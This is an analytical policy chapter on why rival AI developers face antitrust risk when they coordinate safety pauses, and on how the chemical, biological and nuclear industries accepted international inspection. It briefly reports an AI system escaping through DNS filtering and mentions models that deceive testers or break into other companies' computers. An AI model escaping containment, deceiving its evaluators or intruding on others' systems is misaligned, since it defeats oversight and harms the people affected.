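Frontier developers have exchanged jailbreaks, test results and progress curves, largely without asking permission. A joint slowdown is harder because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may be illegal, even if the reason is good. When Dario Amodei proposed a joint slowdown in September 2026, he asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government might also refuse to let American companies slow down, or to let foreign inspectors see what they are building.

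### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition (or antitrust) statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

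If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, it becomes scarce and expensive, and customers have nowhere else to go. AI developers that agreed to delay their next models or limit the models' abilities would similarly be withholding a better product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes make an exception for an output restriction when the product couldn't exist without it. Football clubs, for example, must agree on the rules before they can sell a match. But an AI company can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals, so that exception may not help much.

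The wording of European law fits a capability limit even more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission did not have to show that they had fixed a price. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, more than three times the maximum for a frontier developer under the AI Act.

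Article 101 also has a written exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than they need to and leave real competition in place. American law has no equivalent list, although courts consider some of the same factors under the rule of reason.

Companies can also break competition law by exchanging information. A developer that learns its rival's next model is six months away can postpone its own launch or keep its prices up, even if the two have agreed to nothing. Learning how the rival tests its models for knowledge of biological weapons wouldn't help it do either, so test methods are much safer to share than release plans. Access to an unreleased model is a harder case, because a competitor might need it for a safety test but could also use it to work out what is about to go on sale.

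### Sharing an incident report

Warning each other about accidents is among the least legally risky things companies might do together. Felstead thinks most collaboration of this kind would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. A warning that helps a rival repair its sandbox makes AI products safer and does not reduce their supply.

Including commercial details in an incident report can make it legally riskier to share. After the September escape through its DNS filtering, OpenAI could have told other developers which filter failed and what fixed it. Adding that the repair would delay a model until January would have been riskier. The EU's Court of Justice has held that competitors can infringe competition law by exchanging sensitive information at a single meeting, so a cautious company would have a lawyer or a neutral third party remove the commercial details first.

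The United States has a precedent for protecting such warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. That exemption would arguably cover a warning about an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, but probably not a warning about a model that deceived its testers without attacking anything, even though developers may need the latter more.

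### Adopting a common test

Rivals in many industries write technical standards together, and the law usually tolerates it. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures and standards bodies two main protections. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and if they notify the authorities in advance, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. Felstead thinks jointly designing tests for dangerous behaviour, or exchanging benchmarks, would probably fit within the Act.

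The European Commission's guidelines also treat standards fairly leniently if anyone can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, companies can get access to the standard on fair terms and nobody has to comply. Under that last condition, developers could adopt a common safety test with little legal risk if each remained free to ignore it. They would need much more justification for promising not to release any model that failed, because the test would then determine which models reach the market.

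Staff at AI companies may be more open to examination by rivals than one would expect. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, draws on a 2023 survey of 51 experts by Schuett and colleagues, in which scrutiny of one laboratory by another was among the least popular measures. Respondents from AI companies still rated it 1.2 on average, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), while academics rated it 0.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the resistance came from company staff.

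### Agreeing to pause

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett wrote the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and the other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models. The first developer would find out what had gone wrong and add safeguards, and work would resume once the model reached a safety threshold.

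Besides pausing training, developers would hold back related research and restrict access to similar models already on sale. OpenAI's September pause left ChatGPT running as usual, so developers would give up more under this plan. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a threshold high enough that models would rarely cross it, but they don't say where it should be.

They describe four versions of the plan, and Felstead assesses each under American law:

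| Version | What holds companies to it | Who decides when work resumes | US antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each company | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies, with penalties | The companies together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Uncertain |
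| Pausing requirements | A law | A regulator | None |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would be more reliable than public pressure and easier to get than a law. They also think separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, since one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. American courts have long been willing to find a conspiracy among companies that dealt only with a common intermediary. An independent auditor applying objective tests would give the companies a better argument, but it would be unwise to call the arrangement legally safe.

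Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works better if companies commit to it, notify each other, allow verification and punish cheating, but that all of these also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In an assurance game, a company will slow down only if it is confident that others will too, and the documents that would give it that confidence would also be the most damaging to it in court.

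The closest American precedent suggests that the companies would struggle to defend the pause as necessary for safety. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. That reply might persuade a judge, but only after years of litigation.

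The companies might do slightly better in Europe. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because this would save electricity and benefit the environment. A promise not to sell AI models that fail a safety test is somewhat similar. A frontier pause is less so, because it would stop the companies' best models, whereas the washing-machine makers gave up their worst products and kept competing with their best.

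#### The September lawsuit

Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

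The evidence described in the complaint looks thin. It is mainly the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on the day the essay appeared, and the July letter in which staff asked a government to act. American courts generally require more than similar public statements or actions by rivals. But OpenAI later disclosed its quiet work with Google and Anthropic, which gives the plaintiffs something to ask about, even if the three were discussing only a standards body.

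Even an unsuccessful suit can discourage companies from cooperating, because the potential damages are large. Suppose a court found that a six-month slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each. The damages would be $300 million, which US antitrust law would triple to $900 million. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, or to a company slowing down alone, so OpenAI's own pauses aren't in dispute.

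AI company leaders disagree about how much antitrust risk should hold them back. Dario Amodei wanted a waiver to cover the conversations themselves. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller partly supports Altman's position, arguing that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of incident reports and tests, but less plausible for capability limits.

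### What could make cooperation safer

Official guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements that seemed very unlikely to do harm. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. An agreement that included all the leading AI developers might fail both tests.

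In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance on AI safety in particular. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general also responded. Their views matter because they can bring their own cases whatever the federal agencies decide.

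A company could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a particular plan. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the last answer may explain why AI companies had not asked by 2025. Even a favourable letter doesn't stop the department from changing its mind or a customer from suing.

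Congress can give stronger protection, as the main options show:

| Remedy | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Would it cover a pause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency guidance | No | Only if the agencies say so |
| Business review letter | No | Only the plan that the letter approves |
| Cooperative research act | No, but it can limit the damages | No, unless Congress amends it |
| Legislated exemption | Yes, within its terms | It depends on the wording |
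| Legal duty to pause | Yes, for companies that obey it | Yes |

The research act does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that have a time limit, a clear safety trigger and a process that outsiders can review. Another possibility is the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a legal defence for carrying out those agreements. Using this law would also put the White House in charge of the pause.

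Several members of Congress tried to create an exemption in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, covers sharing information about the risks of frontier models. A Google executive praised the bill in a release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026) for giving the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Bob Latta of Ohio, would also exempt exchanges whose only purpose is to coordinate delays meant to reduce security risks.

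Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Opposition hardened as the companies began to talk about slowing down. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history work together under an exemption.

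An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission. A pause in training would apply everywhere at once, so companies that agreed to one with the US government's approval could still face a cartel case from the Commission. The Commission is the only body that now has supranational powers over frontier developers, and it also enforces the competition rules that a private pause might break. If it wanted developers to slow down, it would do better to order a slowdown than to let them agree on one.

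### How safety talks could shelter a cartel

Many people suspect that the companies want an antitrust exemption for commercial reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a way to structure them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by the companies to protect their businesses from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

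The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Frontier developers spend enormous sums trying to outdo each other, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less on training while still charging for their existing models. In the worked example of the two-firm race, each firm's expected prize rises from 37.5 to 47.5 when both switch from haste to care, even if neither is concerned about disasters. A cartel also makes its members better off by restraining them, but they gain at their customers' expense, whereas the firms in the example gain because fewer disasters destroy the prize. Outsiders would find it hard to classify an agreement that produced both kinds of gain.

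A common test can also exclude small competitors unintentionally. If a test costs $20 million per model, Anthropic could pay for it with less than three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while a developer with revenue of $100 million a year would have to spend a fifth of that revenue. The larger companies could reduce this problem by paying for the test through a levy based on revenue, and their willingness to do so would be some evidence of their motives.

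The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust specialists in November. Most of them opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said it isn't the agencies' role to trade competition against safety, and one thought regulation in advance would be better than any private agreement. The Chamber didn't name the respondents or say how many there were, so the panel is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view is.

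Their caution seems right for capability limits, where the companies' interests only partly overlap with the public's, but excessive for incident reports. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (quoted in Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). A company lawyer who read that and had no guidelines to consult might well advise against sending even a useful warning.

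### What Washington will allow

At a summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, stated the US government's position on international oversight: "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance should be local because central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He added that focusing on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and keeps poorer countries from taking part.

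Kratsios also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear". The dialogue, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 along with a scientific panel, is only a forum for discussion. The US administration would presumably object far more to an inspectorate. The United States could also veto any attempt by the Security Council to create one, as could the four other permanent members.

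The administration has been much less hostile to control over AI when it holds that control itself. Kratsios offered other countries AI "under your control", built with American technology. Four months later, the Commerce Department's export controls cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Huamani reported that in mid-September President Trump was still calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". By the end of the month, he had a task force and a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

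In September, the United States also gained a hotline with China for AI incidents. This is a real change of tone, but it is consistent with the February speech, in which Kratsios hoped for more "bilateral diplomacy". The hotline lets either government warn the other about an accident, but gives neither a right to inspect anything. A company's information reaches the other side only if the company tells its own government and that government passes it on. Still, the two governments have to agree on what is worth a call, which is a start on the common definition of an incident that any larger agreement would also need.

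The export controls also matter for inspection because they applied to foreigners inside the United States. If an international inspectorate had existed in June, a French or Japanese inspector at Anthropic's offices would probably have needed an American licence to look at either model, even with Anthropic's consent.

### What Beijing proposes and Chinese developers have signed

China's government talks about international governance far more warmly. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. It presents the organisation largely as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries. Its proposals so far offer cooperation but no inspections, so they give little indication of whether it would let foreigners examine DeepSeek or Alibaba.

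Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of Western ones. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers and to be open about the models' capabilities and limitations. The wording was similar enough to the Western promises to serve as a starting point for a common standard.

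The record of keeping these promises looks weaker. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu had promised to publish one by February 2025. But the Chinese government has stronger powers over its developers than the US government usually claims over American ones. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and in many cases pass a security assessment. These rules focus on content, especially politically sensitive content, but they show that the government can hold back a product. A Chinese company's signature on an international agreement would therefore mean little without the government's approval, and might hardly be necessary if the government had already agreed.

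### Does slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common American objection to a slowdown is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. The Trump administration makes this argument against regulation, and Kratsios described American policy as a strategy for "winning the AI race". Frontier developers make it too, and it is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt. Felstead reports that Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up".

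The best academic reply to this is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri. He argues that countries are giving up lasting safeguards for temporary leads. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, while the United States was doing little to restrain its companies. He also disputes that regulation slows innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. And he argues that unregulated AI makes the winning country less secure, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

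The shrinking gap is good evidence that speed alone did not preserve the American lead, but weaker evidence that the lead was worthless. Benchmark scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a 2% gap can correspond to a larger difference in ability. The figures also predate the faster progress of 2026. Defenders of the race have a better argument than the one Abiri attacks. If AI is starting to do much of the work of building AI, even a short lead could grow quickly, and a few months might matter more than they did in 2024.

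How much a slowdown would cost depends on the size of the lead and on how fast the follower moves. Let G be the lead, measured in months of American progress at full speed. If American developers slow to a fraction f of that speed and Chinese developers move at a fraction r, then after t months the lead is

G − (r − f) × t

If American developers had a six-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers worked at 80%, the lead would last 20 months. If the Chinese developers worked at full speed, it would last a year. If the Americans stopped completely for six weeks while the Chinese developers worked at 80%, they would lose 1.2 months of their lead. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument is much stronger against an indefinite unilateral halt than against a short delay, because a company or country with a lead can use part of it for safety work and still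 be ahead.

The follower's speed also depends partly on the leader. If Chinese developers make up for some of their shortage of computing power by distilling American models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suspect, releasing American models more slowly would slow Chinese developers too. But nobody outside China can be sure what its developers have built but not released, so those who want to keep racing can reasonably argue that an American slowdown would be based on a guess about r.

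An agreement that held both countries to the same speed would remove most of the objection, because r and f would be equal and the lead would not change. China might refuse for that reason, and would probably want something in return, such as looser controls on chips. Americans who reject any slowdown because of China need to explain why they would not at least try to negotiate such an agreement, and those who favour a slowdown, how each side would check the other. In its June essay, Anthropic asked for verification among developers in several countries, which no company can arrange in China without Beijing's help.

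### How much a company's consent is worth

A frontier developer can pause its own training, publish its test results and send rivals a carefully edited warning without anyone's permission. It can also let in outside evaluators, as long as export controls don't bar them. Several companies did these things in 2026. But agreeing with competitors to limit capabilities is legally risky, and a developer can't promise an international inspector access that its government might forbid.

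Governments can also impose oversight without a company's consent. If the United States and China signed a treaty limiting the speed of AI development, American developers would have to obey the law implementing it, whatever their chief executives had said beforehand. Their consent would then mainly affect how well the treaty worked. Inspectors learn more from a company that volunteers information than from one that answers only what they ask, and officials who write a limit need to know what the companies can measure.

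Companies' consent matters politically before there is a treaty. One of the main arguments against making companies slow down is that they would lose too much by doing so, and it becomes less convincing when OpenAI and Anthropic ask for shared limits. But their requests have also aroused suspicion in Washington. A company could make its request more credible by asking for a legal duty to slow down, enforced by someone else, rather than an exemption that would let it write the terms with its rivals. Amodei's November outline for legislation came close to this, but OpenAI's call for common limits later that month left out the government's role.

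## Industries that were asked to accept international inspection

Governments have asked other industries to admit foreign inspectors. Chemical manufacturers helped write the treaty that brought inspectors into their plants. Drug and biotechnology companies opposed a similar plan for biology, which failed in 2001. Nuclear companies accepted inspection in the 1970s, after governments limited what inspectors could see. All three industries had valuable secrets and foreign competitors, as frontier AI developers do.

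### Why chemical companies wanted a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to civilian plants to check that they aren't making any. Many civilian plants could make them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, notes that a single chemical step turns a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink into mustard agent.

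Some American chemical companies had made poison gas in the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate approval of a 1925 ban on using it. The industry changed its position after the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War. From 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of US production capacity, supported a worldwide ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for this support. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They preferred helping to write a treaty to having one imposed on them. They also knew how bad it would look to oppose a ban on poison gas.

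European chemical companies had a new reason to worry about their image after the press revealed in early 1989 that a German firm, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison-gas plant. That September, around 400 delegates from more than 60 countries, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity, met in Canberra. Trade associations from Western Europe, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons. An industry group then met regularly with the treaty's negotiators in Geneva.

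In June 1991 the chemical industry asked the negotiators to make more plants subject to inspection. The draft concentrated on plants that made particular dual-use chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. Companies wanted every capable plant in the world to face a small chance of inspection, rather than their own plants facing a large one. The negotiators extended inspection to more plants, but did not go as far as the industry had asked, partly because several governments were less willing than the companies. The US government wanted to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites, and some developing countries objected because they feared for their young chemical industries.

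The European industry federation wanted to limit one proposed kind of chemical weapons inspection to the most dangerous class of chemicals, partly to protect trade secrets, according to *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991). Most Western governments thought this limit would make the inspections ineffective.

### A planted spy and a covered control panel

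Governments held trial inspections before they finished the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, received reports of trials from New Zealand, and from Britain and Germany jointly. The most revealing trial for companies was at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who didn't know the plant and whose job was to find out as many secrets as he could. By looking around and reading the plant's records, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money.

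The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer spent two and a half days only on spying and had less supervision than the rest of the team. It also argued that a rival could more easily bribe an employee than plant a spy among international inspectors and get that person sent to the right factory.

The main safeguard to come out of the trials was managed access, in which inspectors explain what they need to establish and the plant's managers propose how to show it without revealing anything else. The managers can cover a control panel, switch off computers, choose a route through the building or have samples analysed on the spot for listed chemicals only. If they refuse entry to a room, they are supposed to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Britain tested a version in which inspectors chose at random which places to enter. According to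 Greco, Britain concluded from four trials at military sites that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored.

Managed access can fail to protect secrets, because an instrument sensitive enough to find a banned chemical can also detect other substances. In *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a US Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a plant that made rocket propellant. Samples revealed the ingredients and much about the manufacturing process, all of it classified. Later research found that the analytical instrument could still reveal secrets after cleaning.

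The treaty therefore also has rules for handling what inspectors learn. These are in an annex that is as legally binding as the treaty's articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*. An early draft that Greco describes sorted information into four groups: what anyone could see, what member governments could see, what only the inspectorate could see, and what could never leave the plant. Staff would sign secrecy agreements that still applied after they left.

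However, the draft did not make the inspectorate liable for leaks by its staff, and American companies wanted their own government to compensate them for any damage. Leaked model weights could cost a frontier developer far more than a leaked recipe might cost a pesticide company, and it is hard to see who would insure an AI inspectorate against such a loss.

### The price of staying out

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Members may not trade the two most tightly controlled classes of chemicals with countries outside the treaty (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). According to Senator Joe Biden, the United States had itself insisted on sanctions against countries that stayed out. By 1997 those sanctions threatened American industry because the Senate had not yet approved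 the treaty. Fred Webber, the president of the manufacturers' association, warned in a letter of losing "hundreds of millions in overseas sales" (Federation of American Scientists, *Business backs the CWC*).

Small companies were less enthusiastic. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, noted that Webber's association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Ralph Johnson of the Dixie Chemical Company worried that a visitor could learn the company's methods from a production line's layout and temperatures.

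Biden replied that a couple of thousand companies with plants like Johnson's would share about 20 inspections a year. Each company would have roughly a 1% chance of inspection each year, if all were equally likely to be chosen. Larger plants faced a heavier burden, but the treaty limited most of them to two routine inspections a year. A plant that made common dual-use chemicals in bulk would get five days' notice of a one-day visit.

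The Senate approved the treaty nine days after the hearing. Congress then weakened its application in the United States by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and banning inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* objected to these limits on verification. Inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000, three years after inspectors started work elsewhere.

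US export law was another obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that some foreigners needed an export licence to inspect an American chemical plant, and that getting one could take six months. It expected Congress to write an exception for the treaty's inspectors. Foreign inspectors at American AI companies could need a similar exception.

### Nearly five thousand inspections

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). By the end of August 2025, it had completed 4,891 in more than 80 countries. It averaged about 190 inspections a year over that decade, despite the pandemic.

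The burden of inspection has also spread, as the chemical companies wanted. India had no more than three industry inspections a year until 2002 and 25 in 2019, according to its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than half of India's 383 inspections up to June 2024 were at general chemical plants, which the industry had asked negotiators to include.

China's civilian industry had received 567 inspections by mid-November 2026, 25 of them that year, according to *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026), a notice from the industry ministry (MIIT). The latest three plants inspected included one in Shanghai owned by Japan's Mitsubishi Gas Chemical. China has not yet offered inspections in its proposals for AI governance, but this record shows that its government will let foreign inspectors into commercial plants when the chemical weapons treaty also opens plants in rival countries.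 Chemical plants are much less secret than AI laboratories, though, and no one sees leadership in plastics as a route to global dominance.

The number of inspections is good evidence that companies can tolerate them, but weak evidence that inspections would catch a determined cheat. Any member can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it, but no member has ever asked for one. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, all since destroyed, but the OPCW has concluded that the former Syrian government continually tried to mislead it about the rest of the programme.

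### The drug industry and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to those sites, and set up investigations of suspected breaches.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the main trade association for American drug companies, accepted the idea of investigating a specific suspicion but opposed routine visits. Its members feared theft more than chemical companies did, because a company might spend years developing a microbial strain that makes a drug efficiently, and a thief would need only a few cells to grow more. They also feared that even a mistaken accusation could ruin a company's reputation. The tanks used to make vaccines can also make germ weapons, so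 an inspector might find something suspicious in an innocent factory.

These companies did not object to every treaty with inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists the same association and the Biotechnology Industry Organization among the supporters of the chemical treaty. But that treaty was a fairly light burden on them. According to Biden's statement at the 1997 hearing, it exempted plants that made ordinary organic chemicals by biological processes.

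#### What trial visits showed

Britain held practice inspections at drug and vaccine plants in the early 1990s, and several other countries held trial visits during the talks. These countries mostly found that managed access could protect commercial secrets and that visitors could usually judge whether a site's work matched its declaration. But the hosts had volunteered, and nobody was trying to hide a weapons programme. Staff can sterilise a tank in hours and grow a new batch from a frozen sample later, so even a thorough visit couldn't prove that a site had never made a weapon.

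In 1994 Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in the United States under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States meant to settle doubts about the Soviet germ-weapons programme. People who followed the talks often cite those visits as one reason American drug companies became wary of inspection.

#### How much the companies' objection counted

By 2001 the draft protocol gave the host country the final say over how much visitors could see. That should have reassured the companies, but it also made the visits less useful. In July the US government rejected the whole approach, saying the protocol would not help catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks then collapsed.

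The government had its own reasons. It wanted to protect its research on defences against germ weapons. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that some of this research was secret and came close to what the convention prohibits. The government also wanted to keep its export controls on biological equipment, which several developing countries hoped to weaken through the protocol.

European drug companies had similar secrets and raised some of the same worries, but European governments kept supporting visits, so commercial secrecy alone can't explain the American decision. The American companies' opposition probably made it easier for the US government to reject the protocol. If they had supported it as firmly as the chemical manufacturers had supported their treaty, the government would have had only its security arguments, and it might well have rejected the protocol anyway.

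### How nuclear inspectors check a plant they can't fully see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons had to accept its inspections. West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with the American one, and they feared that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors. They also objected that companies in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would escape inspection because those countries already had nuclear weapons.

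In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded to the complaint about unequal treatment by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those important to national security. The offer was largely symbolic, since the United States could legally divert material to weapons, but it meant American companies might have to accept inspectors too.

The fear of espionage led to a more lasting solution, which West German researchers helped to develop. Routine inspections would follow the nuclear material and leave the rest of the plant alone. Inspectors would normally go only to agreed "strategic points", where they could measure what came in, what went out and what was in store. They could then do a simple sum:

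missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and has 104 kg at the end, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the difference, but they don't need to know how the plant makes its fuel so efficiently.

Greco describes further protections in the IAEA's standard agreement. The agency could ask only for the minimum information about a plant, and a country could reject individual inspectors and send escorts with the rest. Greco found that the agency had kept secrets well, with few cases of alleged misconduct by its staff. By 1991 critics were more worried that it published too little to give other countries confidence. The best-known theft of nuclear designs in the period was by an insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs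 from the Dutch contractor where he worked in the 1970s and later led Pakistan's enrichment programme.

#### The centrifuge problem

Nuclear material was harder to track in plants that enrich uranium, which means concentrating the part that sustains a nuclear reaction. These plants spin uranium gas in thousands of cylinders called centrifuges, connected by pipes. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, with different piping or more passes, bomb material. Inspectors therefore wanted to see the centrifuge halls, which were what the owners most wanted to hide.

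From 1980 to 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology worked together in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project on how to allow inspections without revealing secrets. Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. They agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year without advance warning, and that operators had to admit them within about two hours of a request. The inspectors would follow an agreed route and check the pipework, while the valuable parts of the centrifuges stayed out of sight in their casings.

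The solution worked because two hours is long enough to cover up a sensitive piece of equipment but much too short to rearrange the pipes and remove the traces of bomb-grade uranium.

#### Companies under direct supervision

Euratom went further than the IAEA because it was supranational. Since the late 1950s, the European Commission has been able to send inspectors into nuclear companies under the Euratom Treaty and punish the companies directly, including by putting them under outside management for up to four months. The Commission used this power in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel manufacturer, after the company unknowingly sent enriched uranium to the United States.

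Euratom's inspection powers may be the closest historical parallel to supranational oversight of frontier developers, and the nuclear industry tolerated them. But member governments agreed to those powers in 1957, when Europe had little commercial nuclear industry that could object. Frontier developers already have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and a great deal to protect.

Limiting inspectors to agreed points also made violations easier to hide. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Some of the work had taken place at a site the IAEA visited regularly, in buildings its inspectors did not enter. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. An AI company that negotiates narrow inspections could expect similar pressure to widen them after the first scandal.

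### Comparing the three industries with AI

Five questions help to compare these cases. The answers are judgements, and the last column describes frontier AI in late 2026.

| Question | Chemicals | Biology | Nuclear | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did governments consult the industry early? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Did the rules protect secrets? | Mostly | On paper | Mostly | No international rules yet |
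| Was there a penalty for staying out? | Yes, lost trade | Weak | Yes, lost fuel and equipment | No |
| Could inspectors count what they were checking? | Mostly | No | Yes | Chips yes, models no |
| Did rivals bear the same burden? | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
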